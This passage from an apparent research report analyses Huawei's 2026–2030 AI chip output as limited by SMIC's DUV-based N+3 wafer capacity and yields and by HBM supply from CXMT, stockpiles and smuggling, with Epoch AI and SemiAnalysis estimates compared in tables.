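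Self-aligned patterning makes only long parallel lines. A circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the factory needs extra masks to cut them, and those masks must be aligned with the lines. Quadruple patterning can reach pitches below 30 nm but restricts the layout, according to chentfred's *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. The article describes a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024 for combining quadruple patterning with litho-etch steps, which would give designers more freedom but reduce density somewhat. The application is evidence of research, but many such ideas never reach a factory.

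### What the extra steps cost

For each added exposure, the factory has to coat the wafer, expose it, develop the resist, etch and clean. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online guide, gives an industry estimate of 30 to 34 exposures for 7 nm-class patterning with DUV, against about nine with EUV. The source is weak, but DUV certainly requires more exposures. If each wafer needs three times as many passes through the scanner, the same scanner finishes a third as many wafers, and SMIC can't freely buy more scanners.

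Small errors also build up. When a film is slightly too thick or thin, the lines it produces come out uneven. The STEEL lab found that N+3's tightest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width. Thinner wires have more resistance, so designers have to allow for signals slower than those in an average wire.

The additional steps can also cause more defects. If they added 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the number of working dies would fall by 13% for a 137 mm² phone chip, by 33% for a 400 mm² die, and by almost half for a 665 mm² die, the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

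Forecasts of very low yields may assume the wrong technique, however. A contributor to the SemiWiki forum argued that they apply to repeated litho-etch, and that self-aligned patterning is much simpler if the layout is regular. The layout of N+3's tightest layers is regular. TrendForce's report that SMIC's 5 nm chips might cost up to 50% more than TSMC's should also be treated with caution, because it came out before Huawei's Mate 70 phones, when no outsider had examined an N+3 chip.

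### From N+2 to N+3

SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, N+2, appeared in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000s, the phone chip with which Huawei returned to designing its own flagship processors after losing access to TSMC. Huawei then stayed on N+2 for longer than many expected. In 2025 its laptop chip, the Kirin X90, was rumoured to use a new 5 nm process, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that it was also made on N+2.

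SMIC's N+3 process arrived in the Kirin 9030 at the end of 2025. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025), the first teardown, described N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology. It reported real gains in density, but found that N+3 was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

STEEL later measured N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. SMIC's standard circuit blocks are 9.5% shorter than in N+2, and the spacing of the transistor gates is 9.5% smaller, so the same circuit takes up 18% less area. SMIC achieved some of this density in ways that have little to do with printing finer lines, by using only two fins per transistor, placing electrical contacts directly above the transistor instead of beside it, and leaving narrower gaps between blocks.

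The 32.5 nm wire pitch attracted attention because Intel's newest laptop chips, made on its much more advanced 18A process, have a pitch of 36 nm. STEEL Team and colleagues themselves called the comparison cherry-picked. These wires only connect transistors within a small block, and Intel can space them more loosely because it has moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* mocked the excitement and said that SMIC had gone from four years behind in 2023 to six years behind now. Some of that scorn may be commercially motivated, since TechInsights and the firm behind the STEEL report sell rival teardowns, and the report attacked TechInsights by name. The two firms largely agree about the chip itself, and both consider N+3 a dense 7 nm-class process that has not caught up with the leaders.

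SMIC is further behind in efficiency than in density. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing. An AI data centre that uses less efficient chips needs more electricity and cooling to do the same work.

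### N+4 and N+5

*China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* (Nikkei Asia, February 2026) cites several sources who said SMIC was working on a process that some call 5 nm-like. But the published figures for SMIC's next two processes are engineering projections by the STEEL lab, which labels both "theoretical".

N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, with shorter circuit blocks and slightly closer gates. At least one more wiring layer would then have to shrink to about 35 nm and would also need quadruple patterning. The lab thinks each change is plausible by itself, but that together they make N+4 harder and more expensive than N+3, with less room for error. Epoch AI uses almost the same density in its forecast for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, so that part of the forecast assumes that a process nobody outside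 SMIC has examined will work roughly as projected.

For N+5, SMIC could move power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. That would free enough space on the front to relax the tightest wires to about 34 nm while raising density to 163.6 million transistors per square millimeter, similar to the high-performance version of Intel's 18A. SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides, and the result would cost much more than Intel's.

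### Yields and cycle times

SMIC doesn't publish yields for these processes. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of the multipatterned wiring. TrendForce, with company figures up to September 2025, still considered the older N+2 the most stable and highest-yielding advanced process in China.

The most specific estimate is Morgan Stanley's, which Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports from a snippet posted on social media. The bank expected 30% of SMIC's AI dies to work by the end of 2025, and expected the company to produce 7,000 wafers a month, mostly for Ascends. If the 30% refers to the 665 mm² dies in the 910 series, it implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. That is better than the 0.26 implied by Epoch AI's assumption of a 70% yield on a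 phone chip, although the bank may also have counted dies with a few cores switched off. Even this supposedly poor forecast would give Huawei around two million dies a year, enough for a million 910Cs.

Epoch AI's 70% figure is an assumption about the Kirin 9020, which SMIC makes on N+2. The Ascend 950 uses N+3, a newer process with more demanding patterning, so its defect density could easily be higher.

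SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a bare wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. 3DTested splits the eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. It describes the TSMC benchmark as a "wafer cycle time", so it is probably fairer to compare SMIC's six months with TSMC's three.

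An Ascend chip that Huawei finished in December 2026 therefore started as a blank wafer around April, and production lines that SMIC opened in the summer will add mostly to 2027's output. The delay also slows learning, because engineers who change an early step must wait six months to see its full effect on working chips. That allows two complete rounds of improvement a year, compared with TSMC's four. Inspections during production give earlier hints, but the electrical test comes at the end.

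### How many wafers the Ascends need

The Ascend 950 uses two dies of 400 mm² each. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 177 such dies, but some would hang over the round edge, and a standard correction leaves about 143 whole ones. At an assumed 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 35% of these, or about 50, have no defects. One wafer therefore supplies about 25 chips, and making 1.5 million chips a year takes about 60,000 wafers, or 5,000 a month.

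The answer depends heavily on how many defects we assume. The table also shows the results if Huawei had kept the 910C's 665 mm² dies, about 80 of which fit on a wafer.

| Defects per cm² (assumed) | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Wafers a month for 1.5 million chips | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer | Wafers a month for 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 85 | 2,900 | 34 | 7,400 |
| 0.26 | 50 | 5,000 | 14 | 18,000 |
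| 0.52 | 18 | 14,000 | 2.5 | 99,000 |

Doubling the defects nearly triples the number of wafers needed for the smaller dies and multiplies it by more than five for the larger ones. This supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei moved to smaller dies to improve yield. A bad year at SMIC could have wiped out production with 665 mm² dies, but with 400 mm² dies production would continue at a higher cost.

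Huawei gave up speed for this safety. The 950 has 40% less processor silicon than the 910C, and N+3's higher density makes up only part of the loss.

Some chips are also lost in packaging, which raises the number of wafers needed. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages work. If the same is true of the 950, the 5,000 wafers a month become about 6,300, and the 14,000 become 17,500.

The real mix for 2026 also includes about 430,000 of the older 910Cs. Making all the 910C dies at SMIC, at the same defect density, would take about 5,000 wafers a month before packaging losses, compared with 3,500 for all 1.07 million 950s. Any TSMC dies Huawei still had in stock would reduce the number of wafers needed, but SemiAnalysis expected those dies to run out by the middle of the year.

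### Does SMIC have capacity to spare?

In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data center AI chips, because DUV's limitations and the newness of the process would lead to low yields on large dies. It suggested that China might continue anyway out of national pride. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that smaller dies and advanced packaging would allow reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability.

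Huawei had already chosen smaller dies by then. Nikkei Asia and Tom's Hardware report that SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, and the 950PR was in mass production when the first article came out. The March argument applies much better to dies near the maximum size, like Nvidia's, than to Huawei's.

Low yields probably wouldn't make the chips unprofitable either. Assuming SMIC charges $20,000 for an N+3 wafer, the silicon in a 950 would cost about $800, or $2,200 with twice the defects. Epoch AI guesses that the 950DT sells for around $20,000. With two 665 mm² dies and twice the defects, the silicon would cost about $16,000 per chip, and TechInsights' argument would be plausible. For the 950, poor yields reduce Huawei's output more than its profit, so the number of available wafers matters more than their price.

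SemiAnalysis thought in September 2025 that SMIC would have plenty of capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips. It estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Ascends would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis wrote that this would supply millions of dies a month, but 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, so it presumably meant millions a year. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 3.4 million working dies a year.

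Other estimates are lower or differ in what they cover. Nikkei Asia's sources put China's advanced output below 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* compares this with an estimate by the bank UBS, which it interprets as covering everything from 28 nm down.

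| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia's sources | China's advanced output | no figure | under 20,000 early in the year | 100,000 (target for 2027 or early 2028) |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| UBS | "Advanced" fabs, possibly including 22 and 28 nm | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more | 150,000–160,000 (China's target) |
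| Morgan Stanley | SMIC wafers, mostly for Ascends | 7,000 | no figure | no figure |

UBS's note refers to "capacity expansion", so its first two figures could be the wafers added each year instead of the total. That would make the jump to 150,000 less strange. The difference between Nikkei Asia's and SemiAnalysis's figures could also come partly from comparing output with capacity, since a factory can have installed machines that aren't yet producing.

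Whether SMIC has spare capacity depends on which capacity estimate is right. Ascend chips would need 6,000 to 11,000 wafers a month at the assumed defect density, depending on how many 910C dies SMIC has to make. Assuming Huawei sells 40 million phones a year with 137 mm² chips, those would take about 10,000 more. Together they would use all or nearly all of the capacity Nikkei Asia describes, before counting other customers, but only about a third of what SemiAnalysis expected for 2026. At twice the defect density, a year's Ascend 950s and phone chips would need about 32,000 wafers a month, which exceeds Nikkei Asia's figure but is still well within SemiAnalysis's.

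SemiAnalysis pointed out that Huawei could make fewer phone chips, since Chinese rivals such as Xiaomi can still buy theirs from TSMC. Instead, Huawei's newest phone chip uses more silicon from SMIC, because its stacked circuits need a second layer.

Reports from 2026 suggest a shortage rather than a surplus. Liang and Li (2026) called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. According to Nikkei Asia, governments help decide who gets that capacity, and Huawei comes first, ahead of Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and others. Cambricon alone wanted to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware warned in *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* that low yields at SMIC could prevent it.

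SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). That figure covers all of SMIC's business, most of it in older chips, so it doesn't show how full the 7 nm lines are. But if 15 designers are competing for wafers, SMIC probably doesn't have spare capacity for tens of thousands more each month. SemiAnalysis could still be right that Huawei, as the favoured customer, gets all the wafers it needs and runs short of memory first.

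### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is also trying to depend less on SMIC. According to SemiAnalysis, it bought almost no wafer fab equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis cited reports that a group of factories it believes Huawei owns and runs could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware describes two dedicated plants with unclear ownership that could exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines once fully operational.

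*Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats allegations, which Huawei denies, that it controls at least 11 factories through state-owned fronts. Not all of these factories would make processors. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, describes a planned memory plant in Shenzhen with the state-backed company SwaySure.

The better-documented plants are at an early stage. Nikkei Asia describes PengXinWei as a base for research and pilot lines, while Dongguan Guangmao, founded only in late 2023, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei's shortage had not ended by September 2026.

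A faster route may be to use SMIC's existing processes at another foundry. The STEEL lab reports that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, on government orders. Huawei has also given Hua Hong technical help. This could spread advanced production over more factories and make it harder to stop by blacklisting one company. However, Hua Hong has mostly made older chips, and it was reportedly still expanding its 28 and 22 nm lines in early 2026.

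A licence gives Hua Hong the manufacturing process but not the machines to run it, and even SMIC has trouble getting a complete set. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors in 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not have the supporting tools needed to turn it into working production lines that year. He still expected SMIC to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month across all its processes.

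## High-bandwidth memory as a limit on Huawei's output

Huawei's Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects HBM to limit Huawei's output more than SMIC's wafer supply, at least until 2028. Beijing seems to agree, as SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM but had not asked for renewed access to TSMC or lithography machines.

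### Prefill and decode

A chip running a language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to read from memory the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. In FP4 a parameter takes up half a byte, so the chip does about four operations per token for each byte it reads. Huawei's 950DT can do 2 PFLOPS and read 4 TB per second, which is 500 operations for every byte. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must use each parameter it reads for about 125 tokens. A long prompt easily provides that many during prefill. During decode, a single conversation provides only one token at a time, so the arithmetic units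 would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. But each user has a separate KV cache, which takes up memory and adds to the data the chip must read. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) concludes that most inference is limited by memory bandwidth rather than calculating speed.

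Huawei designed the two versions of the 950 around this difference. Huawei recommends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. Both use the same processor dies:

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB or 96 GB |
| Bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Likely type of memory | foreign HBM2E | similar to LPDDR | HBM3 or better |

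The 950PR must process about 310 tokens each time it reads the model's weights from memory to use its full computing power. A long prompt still provides that many. In decode, when the model generates its output, the 950PR's slower memory could make it up to 60% slower than the 950DT. The product on sale, the Atlas 350 card built on the 950PR, is a little weaker than the announced chip. TrendForce cites reports that the card has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth.

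Huawei calls the memory in both versions "proprietary HBMs". Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR and thinks its memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Epoch also says CXMT may have made a custom design for Huawei.

### Why stacking is hard

HBM is fast because it is wide. A stack of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, exchanges data with the processor over more than 1,000 wires at once, so no single wire has to be especially fast. (The generations run from HBM2 and HBM2E through HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4.) The wires have to be short and close together, so the memory must sit at the edge of the processor, where space is limited. Manufacturers add capacity by building upwards:

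1. The factory makes DRAM dies on a wafer, leaving room in each for vertical connections.
2. It etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias will carry signals and power between the layers.
3. It attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down the back until the ends of the vias appear. The wafer is then only tens of micrometres thick.
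4. It adds tiny solder bumps to both sides and cuts the wafer into dies.
5. A bonding machine stacks eight or 12 dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor.

Ordinary memory needs almost none of this after the first step. The vias also take up space. SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 DRAM fits 85% more bits into a square millimetre than its HBM3, according to Patel and colleagues. HBM3 dies are three or four times as large as ordinary DRAM dies, Tom's Hardware reports, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. Power has to reach the top of the stack, heat has to escape, and thin dies easily warp or crack.

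Every layer adds another chance of failure. If each bond works 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks will work. At 95% per bond, the figures fall to 66% and 54%. Real stacks do worse than this, because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer can add up over 12.

Manufacturers bond the layers in two main ways. Samsung and Micron press and heat them one at a time. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a resin that conducts heat well, which is faster and keeps the stack cooler. Zakaria (2025) reports in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method. But SK Hynix developed its resin over years with the Japanese company NAMICS and has exclusive rights to it, so CXMT will need to perfect a different resin.

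### Four sources of memory in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could supply:

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | press report of Huawei's plans |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 280,000 calculated from the stockpile, 150,000 speculative |
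| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | model of Chinese production |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | speculative |

The stockpile dates from late 2024. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks by then. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the last month. Press reports and American officials had given months of warning about the controls. Samsung had few other large customers because it had struggled to sell HBM to Western chip designers.

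Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C has eight stacks, but with 80% of packages working, Huawei uses ten for each 910C it can sell and five for each 910B. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, which would have taken 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

This remainder depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. Huawei would have had enough stacks left for only 150,000 chips if it received 70%, and for 410,000 if it received 90%.

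Epoch AI attributes the other 150,000 910Cs to smuggling. It assumes that Huawei put smuggled HBM into some of its 2025 chips, which let it save stockpiled memory for 2026. Epoch estimated the amount from the revenue of two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly helped to smuggle Samsung's HBM. It treated any revenue above the normal level as smuggling and converted it to memory at $15 per gigabyte. It used the same method for the 80,000 950DTs.

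Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. If smugglers charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent enough memory for only about 27,000 950DTs. On the other hand, the method misses any smuggling through other companies. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes partly assembled modules that enter China legally because they don't count as finished AI chips. Chinese companies can then remove the HBM and put it on their own processors.

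### CXMT's plans and its actual production

The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM would need 960,000 working stacks, four for each chip. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses the 96 GB version, which probably has eight-layer stacks, because CXMT is unlikely to be making many stacks of 12. The forecast of CXMT's production behind this estimate comes from Wang and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis:

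| End of year | CXMT's total capacity, wafers a month | Wafers a month for HBM | HBM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

A more optimistic Korean report, cited by Wccftech, says CXMT plans to use 20% of its production, about 60,000 wafers, for HBM3. XMC is much smaller. Its HBM project bought equipment for around 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. That fits Epoch AI's assumption that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

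Most of CXMT's 2026 expansion comes too late for Huawei's 2026 chips. Epoch AI treats the forecasts as production rates reached at the end of the year. It also assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, so it counts wafers that CXMT starts after July towards 2027. These two adjustments cut Epoch's estimate for 2026 by three quarters.

News from late 2026 suggests that CXMT is struggling to turn its wafers into usable HBM. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described delays to CXMT's mass production. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. But at the end of October, Reuters reported that CXMT still expected to begin limited production over the next two months. The August and October reports are compatible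 if CXMT made only trial batches in the summer. Reuters's sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and one said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

These yields are consistent with an earlier estimate. In June, Wang and colleagues assumed that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 worked and that 70% of the stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If all the assembly losses came from bonding, each bond would work about 96% of the time. At that rate, 59% of 12-layer stacks would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

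In late November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Huawei does have some HBM, because the first cluster of 950DTs started work that month, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Downing's report makes nearly a million good Chinese stacks in 2026 look optimistic, though it doesn't disprove the forecast of 30,000 wafers a month, since a factory can start that many wafers and lose most of the stacks.

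The total for 2026 would change little even if Epoch's figure is too high. If Chinese HBM supplied only 120,000 950DTs instead of 240,000, Huawei would make about 1.4 million chips instead of 1.5 million, with 7% less computing power in total. The shortfall would matter more in 2027, when the stockpile is gone.

In early December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of the 960DT to supply their own HBM, according to Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026), which cites The Information. This suggests that Huawei expects a shortage, since a chip designer with enough memory would have no obvious reason to ask. Customers may have their own stocks or access to unofficial channels, but Huawei's request doesn't add any memory to China's total supply.

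The 960DT also needs three times as much memory as the smaller 950DT. It will have 288 GB with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). If Huawei keeps to its original target, the chip will calculate twice as fast as the 950DT. A fixed supply of HBM would therefore be enough for a third as many chips, with only two thirds of the total calculating power, though each chip would be better at decode.

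CXMT's technology probably won't stop it from making better HBM before 2028. Zakaria thinks it can keep improving its DRAM without EUV machines until it is good enough for HBM4. The base die is harder, because the best HBM4 uses advanced logic processes that China lacks. CXMT could make the base die with its own memory process instead, but bandwidth would be about 10% lower. Zakaria expects HBM4E, the next generation, to be difficult for China. Until then, the main problems are yield and volume.

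### Three scenarios to 2030

Epoch AI's best-known figures for HBM come from scenarios that count different sources of memory, so it is easy to confuse them with the estimate for 2026:

| Year and memory counted | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 3.8% of Nvidia's 2026 output |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 0.5% of Nvidia's 2026 output |
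| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| 2028, Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | about 11 million | about 11% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| 2030, very fast Chinese expansion | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch's estimate falls from 3.8% in 2026 to 1% in 2028 because the 2028 figure leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR, which supply most of the 2026 total. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone would grow about eightfold in those two years, while Nvidia's total would grow about fourfold, to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

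Epoch uses the smuggling scenario as an extreme test and calls it implausible. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory in the 80,000 950DTs that Epoch attributes to smuggling in 2026 would cost about $115 million.

The 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. TweakTown reports a much lower forecast of 1.41 million DRAM wafers a month, including 950,000 from CXMT. If Huawei's output fell in proportion, it would be about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents. The calculation also depends on guesses about the Ascend 980's specifications, which Huawei has not published.

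Forecasts of CXMT's growth have risen quickly, however. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. The fast scenario is therefore useful because it allows for CXMT growing faster than expected. But its 12–18% figure compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia's output grew by 50% a year after 2028, Huawei's share in 2030 would be only 5–8%.

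### More memory or more computing per gigabyte

If memory limits production, a company's total computing power equals the amount of HBM it can use multiplied by the computing power it attaches to each gigabyte. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that has only Chinese HBM in this way:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
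| Total gap in computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

Huawei's gap with Nvidia in HBM supply shrinks because CXMT and XMC devote more wafers to HBM and lose fewer stacks in production, but the gap in performance per gigabyte of HBM grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster. In 2026, more HBM would help Huawei far more than better processors would. By 2028, Huawei would still trail Nvidia by a factor of nine even if it had as much HBM.

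The factor of nine rests on an uncertain assumption about Rubin Ultra, the main chip Nvidia will make in 2028. Epoch AI assumes it has 38 PFLOPS and 256 GB of memory, while Huawei's 960 has 4 PFLOPS and 288 GB. Earlier reports gave Rubin Ultra 1 TB, and more recent ones say Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB. With 1 TB per chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many Rubin Ultras, and Huawei's share could be around 4% instead of 1%. Nvidia has good reason to choose less memory while HBM is scarce, but TSMC would then have to be able to make more processor silicon for each gigabyte.

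Huawei could also raise its computing power per gigabyte of memory. If it delivers an Ascend 960 with 8 PFLOPS and keeps the memory at 288 GB, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte at FP4 would be half as large. But such a chip may need more silicon from SMIC, and it would often have to wait for data during decode.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which is a fairer comparison for decode. Its chips with Chinese HBM would provide 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, so Nvidia would still have more than 30 times as much.

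### Doing without HBM

Huawei's most practical substitute for HBM is the memory it already uses in the 950PR. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. A DRAM wafer could therefore supply more than twice as many 950PRs, at 128 GB each, as an HBM wafer could supply 950DTs, at 96 GB each. If Huawei made a chip with this memory that was as fast as the 960, every million would raise its output by about one percentage point of Nvidia's 2028 output. Epoch AI sees no sign of such a plan in the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap through 2029, but thinks the HBM shortage could lead Huawei to adopt one.

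Software can also reduce the need for HBM. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, designed its M4 model to keep the KV cache on solid-state drives, which are much slower than HBM but cheap and plentiful. MiniMax says M4 produces 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that the two chips are equally fast. Nvidia's customers could use similar methods, but these could help Huawei more because it is shorter of HBM than Nvidia is.

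According to Peddie, Huawei is also developing a custom HBM stack with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, and its researchers will present it in February 2027. A stack's bandwidth is the number of connections times the speed of each, so Huawei's design could match HBM4's roughly 2 TB/s with each connection running at 4 gigabits per second instead of 8. The slower connections suit China, which can't make the fastest base dies.

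The design has five layers and uses wafer-to-wafer bonding, so Huawei couldn't remove faulty dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies in every layer worked, 59% of the stacks would be good. If only 35% worked, as Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM3 dies, 0.5% of the stacks would be good. Memory makers can repair some faults with spare cells, but Huawei would still need much better wafers than CXMT's current ones. Zakaria lists more distant alternatives, such as high-bandwidth flash and chips that calculate inside the memory, and says none is close to adoption.

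### The worldwide memory shortage

AI companies' demand has left the world short of DRAM. Wang and colleagues expected supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more than 10% in 2027. The shortage affects Nvidia too, but Epoch AI assumes the company still gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can sell everything they make to legal customers, so they have less reason to risk breaking export rules by selling to Chinese companies.

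The DRAM shortage gives CXMT more money but also a reason to avoid HBM. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025, and about 70% of that was operating profit. Wang (2026) argues in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that these profits give CXMT more resources to expand into HBM. But nearly all the profits come from ordinary DRAM, which currently earns higher margins than CXMT's HBM and yields far more saleable memory per wafer. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing doesn't mention HBM.

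Wang and colleagues forecast 100,000 HBM wafers a month, assuming that the government pushes CXMT to put more wafers into HBM. A company that cared only about profit would probably expand HBM more slowly. State investors own more than 30% of CXMT and waited almost a decade for its first annual profit, so they may well accept lower profits again to supply Huawei.

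## Which machines China still has to import

SMIC and CXMT can expand only as fast as they can get machines, and most of their spending on machines still goes abroad. Chinese toolmakers have become serious suppliers of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. But no Chinese scanner yet prints advanced chips in volume, and many Chinese machines contain foreign parts.

### China's spending on equipment

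China buys more chipmaking equipment than any other country. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, put sales there at $49.3 billion in 2025, almost the same as the year before. The quarterly figures below are also SEMI's, as reported in two TelecomLead articles, *Which are top semiconductor equipment markets in terms of billings?* and *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*, and in 박 (2026), *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증*.

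| Period | Sales in China | World total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $49.5 billion | $117.1 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | $135.1 billion | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $14.6 billion | $33.7 billion | 43% |
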